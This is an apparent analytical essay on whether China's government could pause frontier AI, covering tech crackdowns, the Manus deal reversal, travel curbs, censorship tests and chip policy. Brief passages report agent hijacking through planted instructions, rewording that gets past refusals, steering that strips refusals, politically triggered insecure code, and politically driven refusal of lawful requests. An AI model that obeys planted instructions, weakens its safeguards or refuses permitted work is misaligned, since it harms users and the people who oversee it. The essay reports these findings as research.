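The tutoring ban went furthest, because officials ended a whole line of business. Some companies closed, and others switched to selling goods online or teaching art and music. But parents still wanted help with exams, and many tutors kept teaching in private homes. The state could shut down an industry that advertised and rented classrooms much more easily than it could stop the teaching. A ban on AI development might face the same problem, since officials can see a chatbot in an app store but not an experiment on a company's own servers.

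### What it cost, and how officials retreated

Zhang writes that the erratic policy unnerved investors and deterred people from funding or starting consumer technology companies. Ant's planned listing valued it at more than $300 billion, but when it offered to buy back some of its shares in July 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion. Some of that fall came from the general slump in Chinese technology shares, but regulators had also made Ant reorganise under stricter financial rules, which lowered the profits investors could expect.

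We can't tell from national figures how much the campaign cost the whole economy. According to Singer and Sheehan, growth fell from 8.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and foreign investment turned negative in 2023. But lockdowns and a property crisis came at the same time and probably did more damage than the campaign.

For AI the effect is even less clear. Many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, because its companies led the world in facial recognition. They thought control would not slow the technology and might steer companies towards more useful work. The release of ChatGPT showed that the leaders had misjudged where China stood, but it did not show that the crackdown was to blame. Officials had aimed the crackdown at payments, shopping, ride-hailing and tutoring, and no one in government had ordered labs to stop work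 on language models. Investors who lost money on internet companies may have become wary of AI start-ups too, or they may have moved their money into AI because the state approved of it.

Officials eased the campaign almost as abruptly as they had begun it. Besides softening the generative-AI rules, they tried to revive confidence with stimulus packages and looser regulation, and proposed to relax controls on sending data abroad. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion, which many investors took to mean that Ant's troubles were over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and the audience included Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

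Beijing's retreat from its campaign against technology firms matters as much as the campaign itself in judging whether it could enforce a long pause in AI. The leadership punished its most successful companies for about two years, then relented when the economy weakened. An AI pause would have to last as long as the safety work takes, whatever the state of the economy.

### Why regulation swings from lax to severe

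Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire* offers an explanation for this pattern. She describes a pyramid with the top leaders above the regulators and the regulators above the firms. The leaders can change course at once, but they depend on people below them for information. Regulators who see a problem in a growing industry have little reason to confront it while the leaders praise growth, so they tolerate the problem until it becomes large or embarrassing. Once the leaders show displeasure, agencies rush to prove their loyalty and often go further than the problem requires. The damage then frightens investors, and the leaders change course again.

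In such a system, firms and regulators easily misread each other. Firms take a regulator's silence for consent, when it may only mean that the regulator is waiting for a signal from above. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2021, for example, that the CAC had suggested Didi delay its listing and check its network security. Didi had no explicit order to stop, so it went ahead, which probably looked like defiance to officials. Regulators make their own mistakes, because leaders speak in broad slogans, such as the "Common Prosperity" campaign against extreme wealth, and each agency has to guess how harshly to act. Companies that fear punishment also have little reason to warn officials that a policy is going wrong.

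Zhang's article on AI, written in early 2024, places the industry in the lax part of this pattern. She argues that the Interim Measures and local AI laws do little to protect the public, and that the state mostly uses them to signal to companies and local governments that it wants growth. In her view the state can't commit to strict rules because it makes AI policy, invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products. Facial-recognition companies, for instance, grew partly by using government data and selling to public agencies. American chip controls made officials even more reluctant to regulate strictly. She also warns that lenience could let risks build up until they cause an accident or even a disaster.

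If she is right, a Chinese slowdown in AI would probably come late and suddenly, after something had gone wrong. That would be a poor safeguard against loss of control, since a serious accident of that kind might be irreversible.

Her account fits internet platforms better than it fits politically sensitive AI. Officials blocked ChatGPT within three months of its release, and the CAC wrote a pre-release test for chatbots before any Chinese chatbot had caused a public crisis. They acted early because they already understood how a machine that talks to millions of people could threaten the party's control of information. Officials act early against dangers they recognise, and they recognise political ones most easily. Early action against other risks would require the leaders to see a more capable model as a threat to themselves, and regulators can't decide that alone.

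### DeepSeek's passports and the travel lists

Soon after DeepSeek became internationally famous in January 2025, its executives forbade some employees who develop models to travel abroad freely, according to three people familiar with the company cited by The Information, an American technology news site. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

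Reports differ on who was responsible for taking the passports. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* says that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding them. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel limits. Any company might want to stop rivals from hiring its researchers, so the passports are weaker evidence of state control than the investor screening, which The Information's sources attributed directly to a government.

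In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities were restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, Bloomberg also reported that officials chose people by how important their work was to the country, not by seniority alone.

In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need Beijing's approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The industry ministry did not answer a request for comment. Beijing has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, which makes the report more believable.

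The state can also stop people from leaving the country. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. These rules are public, unlike the list of AI staff who need permission to leave.

Travel limits don't stop researchers from doing their work. A researcher who can't move to California will probably go on training models in Hangzhou, and the Chinese lab keeps the skills that an American lab would have gained. But Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission, and that some who already live abroad may decide not to return. Limits on conferences and visits could also slow the exchange of ideas. Officials imposed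 these measures to protect China's position in AI, so any slowdown would be unintended.

### How Beijing reversed the Manus sale

Manus builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human help, on other companies' models. It started in China and became well known there in 2025. It then moved its operations to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese team and stopped serving customers in China. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion.

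Under measures that took effect in 2021, an office at the NDRC can review foreign investments that may affect national security, and can prohibit them or order them undone. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it was assessing Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that since March officials have barred the Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China. On 27 April the NDRC announced that the review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

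Chinese officials announced the order to revoke the Manus acquisition in a single sentence (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). They gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out, did not name Meta. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the lawyer Kenneth Zhou thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 measures.

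The company's legal home in Singapore did not protect it. The law firm O'Melveny concludes that Chinese officials may claim authority over a company abroad if its founders, core technology or research facilities come from mainland China or still have ties there. Preventing two of the founders from leaving China must also have helped the state enforce its order. Meta, as an American company, could in theory have ignored the order, but the founders were part of what it was paying for.

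The order worked. In August Manus told some users to back up their data while it separated from Meta, and on 1 September it announced that it was independent again, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The separation took just over four months. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that the company then began hiring people to build products for the Chinese market and was working with Chinese model developers. Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, says regulators' abrupt reversal left the industry guessing about the firm's next steps. Global Times belongs to the party's newspaper group and has reason to present the return as a success. Still, Beijing had undone the sale and regained an AI company that had left the country.

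Other firms then had to work out what a one-sentence order meant for them. Some commentators thought the government objected only to the sale of the whole company to foreigners, while others saw a much broader signal. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued against the broader reading in a commentary translated in Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism as *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*. Its title says that AI companies are not banned from going abroad. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that the NDRC's spokesman, Li Chao, denied that the government had ever told technology firms to refuse foreign investment. Yet Bloomberg's sources say that Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms after the deal. A founder choosing an investor that summer could not have known which account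 to trust. Such uncertainty can lead to the kind of misreading Zhang describes and make companies give up deals that officials would have allowed.

The commerce ministry has since proposed export rules that would require a licence for a sale like Manus's. ChinaTalk (2026) describes the rules as effectively codifying the case.

### From blocking a deal to stopping a training run

Officials in these cases cancelled a share sale, fined companies, removed an app, closed an industry, barred people from leaving the country and undid a purchase. Their reasons included financial risk, monopoly, data security, social policy and the loss of technology to a rival. In these cases they never halted a training run, and never withdrew a model because it was too capable or might escape human control.

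The closest cases involve content. In April 2018 the authorities had ByteDance's news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over content they considered inappropriate. Zhang explains that ByteDance blamed algorithms that recommended videos by popularity, regardless of quality or truth, and that officials made it add human oversight. The state did force a company to change an AI system, but it acted because of what users saw, and ByteDance went on developing the technology.

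There is still a good argument that the same powers would be enough to stop a training run. A lab's founder needs licences, government goodwill and permission to travel. If the CAC or a senior party official told DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to stop a run, he would almost certainly do so, and no court would delay the order. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also much smaller than Alibaba was in 2020, when it failed to protect Ant.

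This argument is weak because it assumes officials would want to give the order. The earlier targets were easier to sacrifice. When Beijing closed the tutoring companies, investors and teachers bore most of the loss, no foreign rival gained, and officials hoped that families would spend less. When it undid the Manus sale, China kept a company that Meta had bought. If officials halted a frontier model, the state would lose progress on a national priority, and American labs would move further ahead. Past crackdowns are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept that loss. Stronger evidence would be a case in which officials held back a Chinese lab's strongest system for safety reasons while American labs kept going.

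### What can officials see inside a lab?

A government can't stop a dangerous training run it doesn't know about. An investigation in September 2026 gives some idea of how much Beijing knows. On 10 September Anthropic published a 154-page report that accused seven Chinese labs of misusing its Claude models. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed live customer conversations, some of them sensitive, to Claude and trained their own models on the answers. The CAC then sent officials to both companies to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which relies on The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

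The CAC could clearly get into the labs quickly and make staff answer its questions, but its investigation followed a public accusation by a foreign company. If the accusation is true, two of China's most closely watched labs were sending user data to an American rival, and the CAC either didn't know or chose not to act. If it didn't know, it missed something it cares a great deal about, and it would probably also miss an unexpected ability in an unreleased model, since no rule requires labs to report one.

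Anthropic says Alibaba ran a larger campaign, but Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the company is not the focus of the investigation. This choice of targets also suggests that officials were looking for leaked secrets. To learn how the labs train their models, or what those models can do, they would have needed different questions and probably different staff.

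Chinese specialists who test for dangerous behaviour may have no special access to the models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests of a DeepSeek model in October 2026. It used the same public interface as any paying customer, with no private access from DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Testers in that position can study a model only after its release, so officials who relied on them would get warnings late. State testers may have more access, since Fangcun is not a government body.

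Officials could track computing power more easily than what models can do. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the company that owns the data centre knows who is renting them. Beijing could ask cloud providers to report their biggest customers and labs to report their biggest runs. This would miss work done abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia's chips. For that work, officials would have to rely on what the companies told them, although they could still summon the managers in Beijing.

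To know when to step in, officials would need people able to test an unfinished model for hacking skill or attempts to avoid shutdown, and a lab willing to hand over the model before release. Counting chips would not be enough. The CAC's visits to DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that it could get into a lab, but not that its inspectors would know what to look for.

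## Do censorship duties slow Chinese models down?

Officials could slow a lab down without ordering it to stop, because political compliance takes time, staff and data that the lab would otherwise use to improve its models.

Censorship duties could seriously slow Chinese AI firms in several ways. A company can't release a chatbot to the public until it passes political tests, and failing can delay the release by months. Engineers spend time on test questions and keyword lists that they could spend improving the model. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, explains that developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data as well as filter the model's answers. The economist Stephen Roach argued on interest.co.nz in 2023 that censorship had narrowed and distorted the text that Chinese models would learn from. Companies might also avoid the risk of a forbidden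 answer by selling narrow business tools, which need less general ability than a chatbot that has to discuss any topic.

### Helen Toner's forecast

In May 2023 Helen Toner of CSET expected the rules to push Chinese companies towards business customers. In Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023), she said that business tools with narrow uses are easier to train and to keep within tight limits, and that China would struggle to "push the frontier of the field forward". She spoke before the CAC softened its April draft, so she was partly predicting the effects of rules that never came into force.

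Her forecast about products has not held up well. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all offer public chatbots. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed the generative-AI filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, which cites the CAC. Many of the 988 are probably specialised services, but companies clearly still make products for the public. A focus on business might not have been a weakness. A South China Morning Post column, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, argued that people who worried about censorship underestimated the potential of models built for particular industries.

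Toner's forecast about the frontier is harder to judge. Singer and Sheehan wrote that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, put Chinese models at the global frontier, but Epoch AI's index shows Chinese models several months behind. Chinese labs have followed the frontier closely without pushing it forward, much as Toner predicted. But she expected regulation to be the cause, and the lag doesn't show whether it was.

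### How long approval takes

The best-known evidence of delay is a July 2024 Financial Times report on the CAC's political testing, summarised by Euronews (2024) and other outlets. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first round for unknown reasons and passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting" (Marketing-Interactive). This is one anonymous account from the early days of the system, so it doesn't establish how long firms typically wait. It is consistent with ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which reports that the authorities test a model directly in several cycles.

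Officials now handle many more filings. Singer and Sheehan give 64 services for 2023 and 238, or about 20 a month, for 2024. If AppInChina's total is right, another 686 followed in the next 18 months, about 38 a month. The CAC therefore seems able to keep up with demand, though these totals don't show how long each company waited.

Waiting for approval can also delay a model's release more than it delays the lab's research. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and opens it to the public in May. The lab loses four months of revenue and user feedback, which could hurt a start-up such as Moonshot badly. But its researchers can use the model from January and start training the next one, because the Interim Measures exempt work inside the lab. Anyone who compares models by release date would still count those four months as part of China's lag, so some of the measured gap may be time spent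 waiting for approval.

### What the models refuse and get wrong

Users of Chinese chatbots clearly get worse answers about Chinese politics. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions on the subject, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

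The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill can't explain all of it. But Pan and Xu warn that they haven't shown regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, for instance, came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused less than later models, but its university origins could also explain the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China and 24 percent of the same requests about a foreign country. For American models, the figures were 23 percent and 0 percent.

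The researchers then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests rather than help with them. Three of the four agreed to classify everything, and they correctly recognised 95 percent of the criticism that involved no organising. Yet the Chinese models had refused 42 percent of requests for help with such criticism. This suggests that political training mostly changes what a model is willing to do and leaves its understanding intact.

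Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. Much of the censorship it found was in altered answers, which a user may not notice. For example, the model's final answer sometimes differed from its reasoning.

### Do uncensored versions reason better?

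If political training made a model worse at mathematics or coding, removing its effects might make the model better. Two groups have tried this.

Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer censored questions and called the result R1 1776. According to The Decoder, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored replies. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776* that the retrained model performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. The company tested its own product, so it had an interest in showing that the retraining did no harm.

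Researchers at another company, Multiverse Computing, published more detailed scores. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) changed the internal signals of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B model while it ran, so that it refused fewer political questions.

| Test | Original model | With fewer political refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of sensitive questions about China | 92.4% | 23.8% |
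| Refusal of harmful requests | 99% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Coding | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Following instructions | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Health questions | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Philosophy questions | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Engineering questions | 76.9% | 67.7% |

The changed model answered far more political questions but was no better at anything else. Its engineering score fell by nine points. There is no obvious reason why political refusals would help with engineering, so the intervention probably disturbed other abilities. These results are good evidence that the refusals do little harm to the model's reasoning.

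Neither experiment could restore data that a lab had filtered out before training or recover the time its engineers had spent on compliance. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources. But García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the Qwen model still contained a great deal of information about censored subjects, including opposing views of them. They concluded that it is extremely hard to remove a topic completely from the huge datasets used to train modern models.

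Biased text is also a problem for American labs, which absorb some of the same controlled media when they train on Chinese text. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of four American models in which the Chinese-language response was rated more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Missing data most clearly harms the censors' own tools. Software that detects subversive posts needs examples of them, and censorship makes those examples scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites studies in which extra data did not correct the resulting bias, and finds that AI has not replaced human censors.

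### Code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible harm to a model's work outside politics. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human grader on about 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

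CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details, compared with 27.2 percent when the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. It collected 250 answers for each of 121 combinations of details, so the gap is about 20 answers, and one or two combinations could differ that much by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

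R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's online filters could not have caused the refusals.

The company doesn't know why the code got worse. It guesses that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate certain names with something negative and then written worse code for those customers. If so, political training can have unintended effects, but they don't seem to have made R1 weak at coding overall. According to Lawfare, a Western open-source model produced vulnerable code in 16 percent of cases on the same baseline test, compared with 19 percent for R1.

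### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Chinese labs differ from American ones in chips, money and staff as well as in censorship. CNBC named both regulation and American chip sanctions as obstacles to a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. To measure the effect of censorship separately, a lab would have to train the same model twice on the same chips, once with the political filters and once without, and compare the engineers' hours. Few companies would pay for that at frontier scale, and a Chinese company would take a political risk by publishing the result.

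Comparisons among Chinese models provide limited evidence, but they show that a model can refuse many politically sensitive questions and still reason well. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B refused 92 percent of the sensitive questions in the steering experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues, yet did well in mathematics and coding. In *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's earlier QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts on subjects that DeepSeek's R1 censors. It performed at a level comparable to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters, which might suggest that lighter censorship helps performance. The two refusal figures aren't directly comparable, because the steering experiment used other questions and also counted propaganda as refusal.

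Officials have added standards and labelling rules since the Interim Measures took effect, but the gap AISI measures in hacking skill between open and closed models narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026. Censorship could have slowed this narrowing, but it can't have been an overwhelming obstacle.

Censorship duties therefore seem to harm mainly public products, which launch later, refuse some questions and answer others falsely. They probably have little effect on frontier capability. A lab loses some staff time and data, and revenue from a delayed chatbot arrives late, but the lab can train its next model in the meantime. The burden would be greatest for a lab with very little money or very few engineers.

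### Zhang's case that the rules help the industry

Zhang goes further, reading the Interim Measures as a signal for growth and arguing that they speed up Chinese AI. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by shaping expectations and helping people coordinate. She thinks China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

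One objection, supported by her own article, is that the Chinese government isn't lenient about politics. China was the first country to require a security assessment before a generative AI service could launch, and Apple removed over a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect.

Strict political control can still help domestic companies. Singer and Sheehan note that regulation and censorship had long shielded Chinese technology firms from their main Western competitors, which allowed them to expand quickly at home. China's block on ChatGPT similarly spares Chinese labs from competing with OpenAI for ordinary Chinese users, although they still have to pass the CAC's tests.

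The tests may also be less of a burden than they sound. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* mentions a study at Fudan University in Shanghai that asked chatbots difficult questions about core socialist values. ByteDance's Doubao scored highest, but only 66.4 percent of its answers were acceptable. This suggests that a leading chatbot can stay on the market without a perfect political record, though it doesn't mean that Doubao should have failed the official tests, since the study didn't use their questions.

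Singer and Sheehan suggest why officials might tolerate this. A chatbot answers each user separately, while a social-media post can reach millions of people, so the party keeps its control of information even if a model tells one person something forbidden about Taiwan. This explains some of the easing since 2023, but a user can post a screenshot, and one person can use a chatbot to write a petition for thousands to sign. Developers seem to worry about organising in particular. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to mobilise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government.

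Zhang's argument is strongest on harms that don't threaten the party. She says problems such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet become a serious danger to social stability, so officials had little reason to be strict.

### Does avoiding topics make a model safer?

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested that teaching a model to refuse political questions does little to prevent a disaster. DeepSeek's models have shown similar weaknesses. VentureBeat reports that NIST, the American standards agency, found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over a model during a task. Political refusals are also weak. When Liu and colleagues reworded English requests that Chinese models had first refused, the models helped with about three-quarters of them.

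Censorship can also make a model look more careful than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with propaganda and other information operations, and Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. After a further test with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, the paper concluded that political censorship, rather than safety training, explained part of two Chinese labs' results.

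The Qwen experiment gives the most direct evidence that political refusals can be separate from refusals of harmful requests. In the 80-billion-parameter model, most political refusals disappeared, while the model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter version, the same method cut that rate from 99 to 55 percent. Many people have innocent reasons to remove censorship from an open-weight model, as Perplexity did, but with a small model they might also weaken its protection against criminal use.

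The filing system could be more useful for safety than the political training is. An earlier technical document for the filing, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. Officials could add tests for dangerous abilities to the filing system without building a new bureaucracy, though the tests would miss any model a lab kept for its own use.

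## Does the push for self-reliance speed up frontier work?

The CAC's political tests take labs some time, but the party-state could more than make up for the delay with money, chips and a sense of urgency. Beijing has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, and it has wanted to depend less on foreign technology, especially chips, for even longer. The two policies can conflict for a lab such as DeepSeek, because one official may want the best possible model soon while another wants the lab to stop buying the American chips it would train that model on.

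### How a national plan reaches a company

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Sales of facial-recognition cameras count towards these totals just as sales of language models do. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see what generative models could become.

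Such a plan reaches companies through provincial and city officials. After the State Council announces a goal, provinces write their own versions with their own numbers, and local leaders compete for companies because they need results to show their superiors. The government venture funds that the plan redirected towards AI dated back to 2005. Singer and Sheehan point out that these funds brought money to inland regions that private investors avoided. That may have helped the regions, but it was an inefficient way to build a frontier lab, since all six main labs are in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen.

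AI+ has followed the same pattern. China's leaders announced it at their annual economic conference in December 2024, but it had no detailed plan for eight months. Singer and Sheehan liken it to a meme, a slogan that helps officials anywhere in the system find resources for AI projects. Liaoning, a north-eastern province known for heavy industry, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027.

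In August 2025 the State Council called for AI applications such as smart devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, across six areas that include scientific research, industry and public administration. It also called for better base models, but its headline targets are for adoption.

The national legislature approved the current Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In its recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, the party leadership called for AI+ across the whole economy. It reserved the phrase "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in a short list of technologies that included chips, machine tools and basic software but not AI models. This suggests that Beijing worries more about the foreign hardware Chinese AI runs on than about the models themselves.

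Official targets are a poor guide to what companies will achieve. Qian argues that many American fears about China come from mistaking policy ambitions for capabilities. Her example is data, which Beijing treats as a strategic national asset. Labs now make much of their progress in post-training, when they refine a model on specialised examples and tasks. China's industry for producing such data is still at an early stage, despite signals from the central government.

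### How much money goes to frontier training?

Official budgets don't separate money for training frontier models from money for spreading AI through the economy, so any split is an estimate. A few published sums show the rough scale of the spending.

| Money | Amount | Who pays | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the national chip fund, or "Big Fund", May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | State | Chip industry |
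| National AI Industry Investment Fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | State | Shares in AI companies of all kinds |
| Shanghai's AI vouchers, July 2025 | 1 billion yuan ($140 million) | City | Computing power, model access and data for many local firms |
| Alibaba's three-year plan, February 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Company | Cloud and AI data centres |
| DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, 2026 | 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) | Mixed | Frontier research and computing power |

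DeepSeek is the clearest case of state money reaching a frontier lab. According to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, founder Liang Wenfeng supplied 40 percent of the company's funding round. His share was about 20 billion yuan, equal to a third of the national AI fund's entire capital. The other investors together put in about 30 billion, so the state fund's share must have been smaller than that.

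The state's role may have looked larger during the talks, when TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the Big Fund would be one of the lead investors in a 70-billion-yuan round. The final round was smaller, and Bloomberg later named the national AI fund as the state investor. The two reports may partly describe the same money, because the Big Fund helped finance the AI fund.

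Spending on diffusion (spreading AI through the economy) is much harder to add up. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, state enterprises and local governments rushed to install its models, despite billions of dollars of debt. Officials used them to search for missing people, and doctors used them to help plan treatment. Singer and Sheehan compare this rush to the period after the 2017 plan, when the same bodies bought AI products to show they were serving the leadership's priorities.

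Little of that spending would have reached DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and earns money only when customers use its own servers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes the 2025 wave of installations as largely a fad, though some business customers stayed and now pay for access. Liang reportedly expects hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from businesses this year. If so, diffusion helps fund DeepSeek's research, but investors have supplied far more.

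Chips and diffusion almost certainly receive most of the state's AI money, and frontier training gets far less than either. The chip fund alone has nearly six times the capital of the AI fund, which has to support many companies besides the frontier labs. Shanghai's vouchers can help a start-up rent a few processors but are too small to pay for a frontier model. Alibaba plans to spend more than six times the national AI fund's capital, although its plan also covers ordinary cloud computing.

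State money can also serve its intended purpose poorly. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, argues that AI+ relies on a method that worked for mobile payments and food delivery. The government signals what it wants, and local governments and private investors fund many projects, some of which succeed. But those apps used technology that already worked, while fitting AI to a hospital's procedures takes months or years of development. Local governments are also short of cash, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade.

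The shortage of private money didn't last for the leading labs, as DeepSeek's fundraising and Z.ai's stock-market value show. Singer's warning may still apply to the hospital projects, which have no famous model to attract investors. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, a later article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Singer adds that provinces could waste a great deal by competing to do the same thing, a cycle that people in China call "involution". Frontier labs would also lose out if provincial data centres bought scarce chips and left them idle.

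### American controls and the case for Chinese chips

Until 2022, a Chinese lab had little reason to train on Chinese chips. Nvidia's were better, and researchers everywhere knew its software, CUDA. Beijing was already promoting self-reliance through its "Dual Circulation" strategy, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed AI chips, but switching away from Nvidia would have made a lab's models worse.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Singer and Sheehan judge that the practical effect was modest at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed weaker ones that complied with the rules. Nobody in Beijing could have known that in advance, and officials who had argued for domestic chips on grounds of national pride or industrial policy could now argue that Washington might cut off the supply at any time.

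American policy then gave them more evidence. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, became scarce in 2025 when the United States tightened its rules. That summer Washington allowed sales again, on condition that Nvidia hand over 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States did not sell China even its "third-best" chips. Beijing then moved to restrict purchases of Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025).

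Chinese officials began a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy domestic ones in the meantime, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. They also told companies to justify their H20 orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding would have to use only Chinese AI chips. Private labs that build or rent data centres without state money could still use Nvidia's chips, but the rule gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large protected market.

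The same thing happened with a better chip, Nvidia's H200. The Trump administration approved its sale to China in January 2026, but by late April disagreements over terms in both countries had held up deliveries. Washington therefore isn't the only reason that Chinese labs lack American chips. Beijing's own reluctance also makes it harder for a lab to train a model this year.

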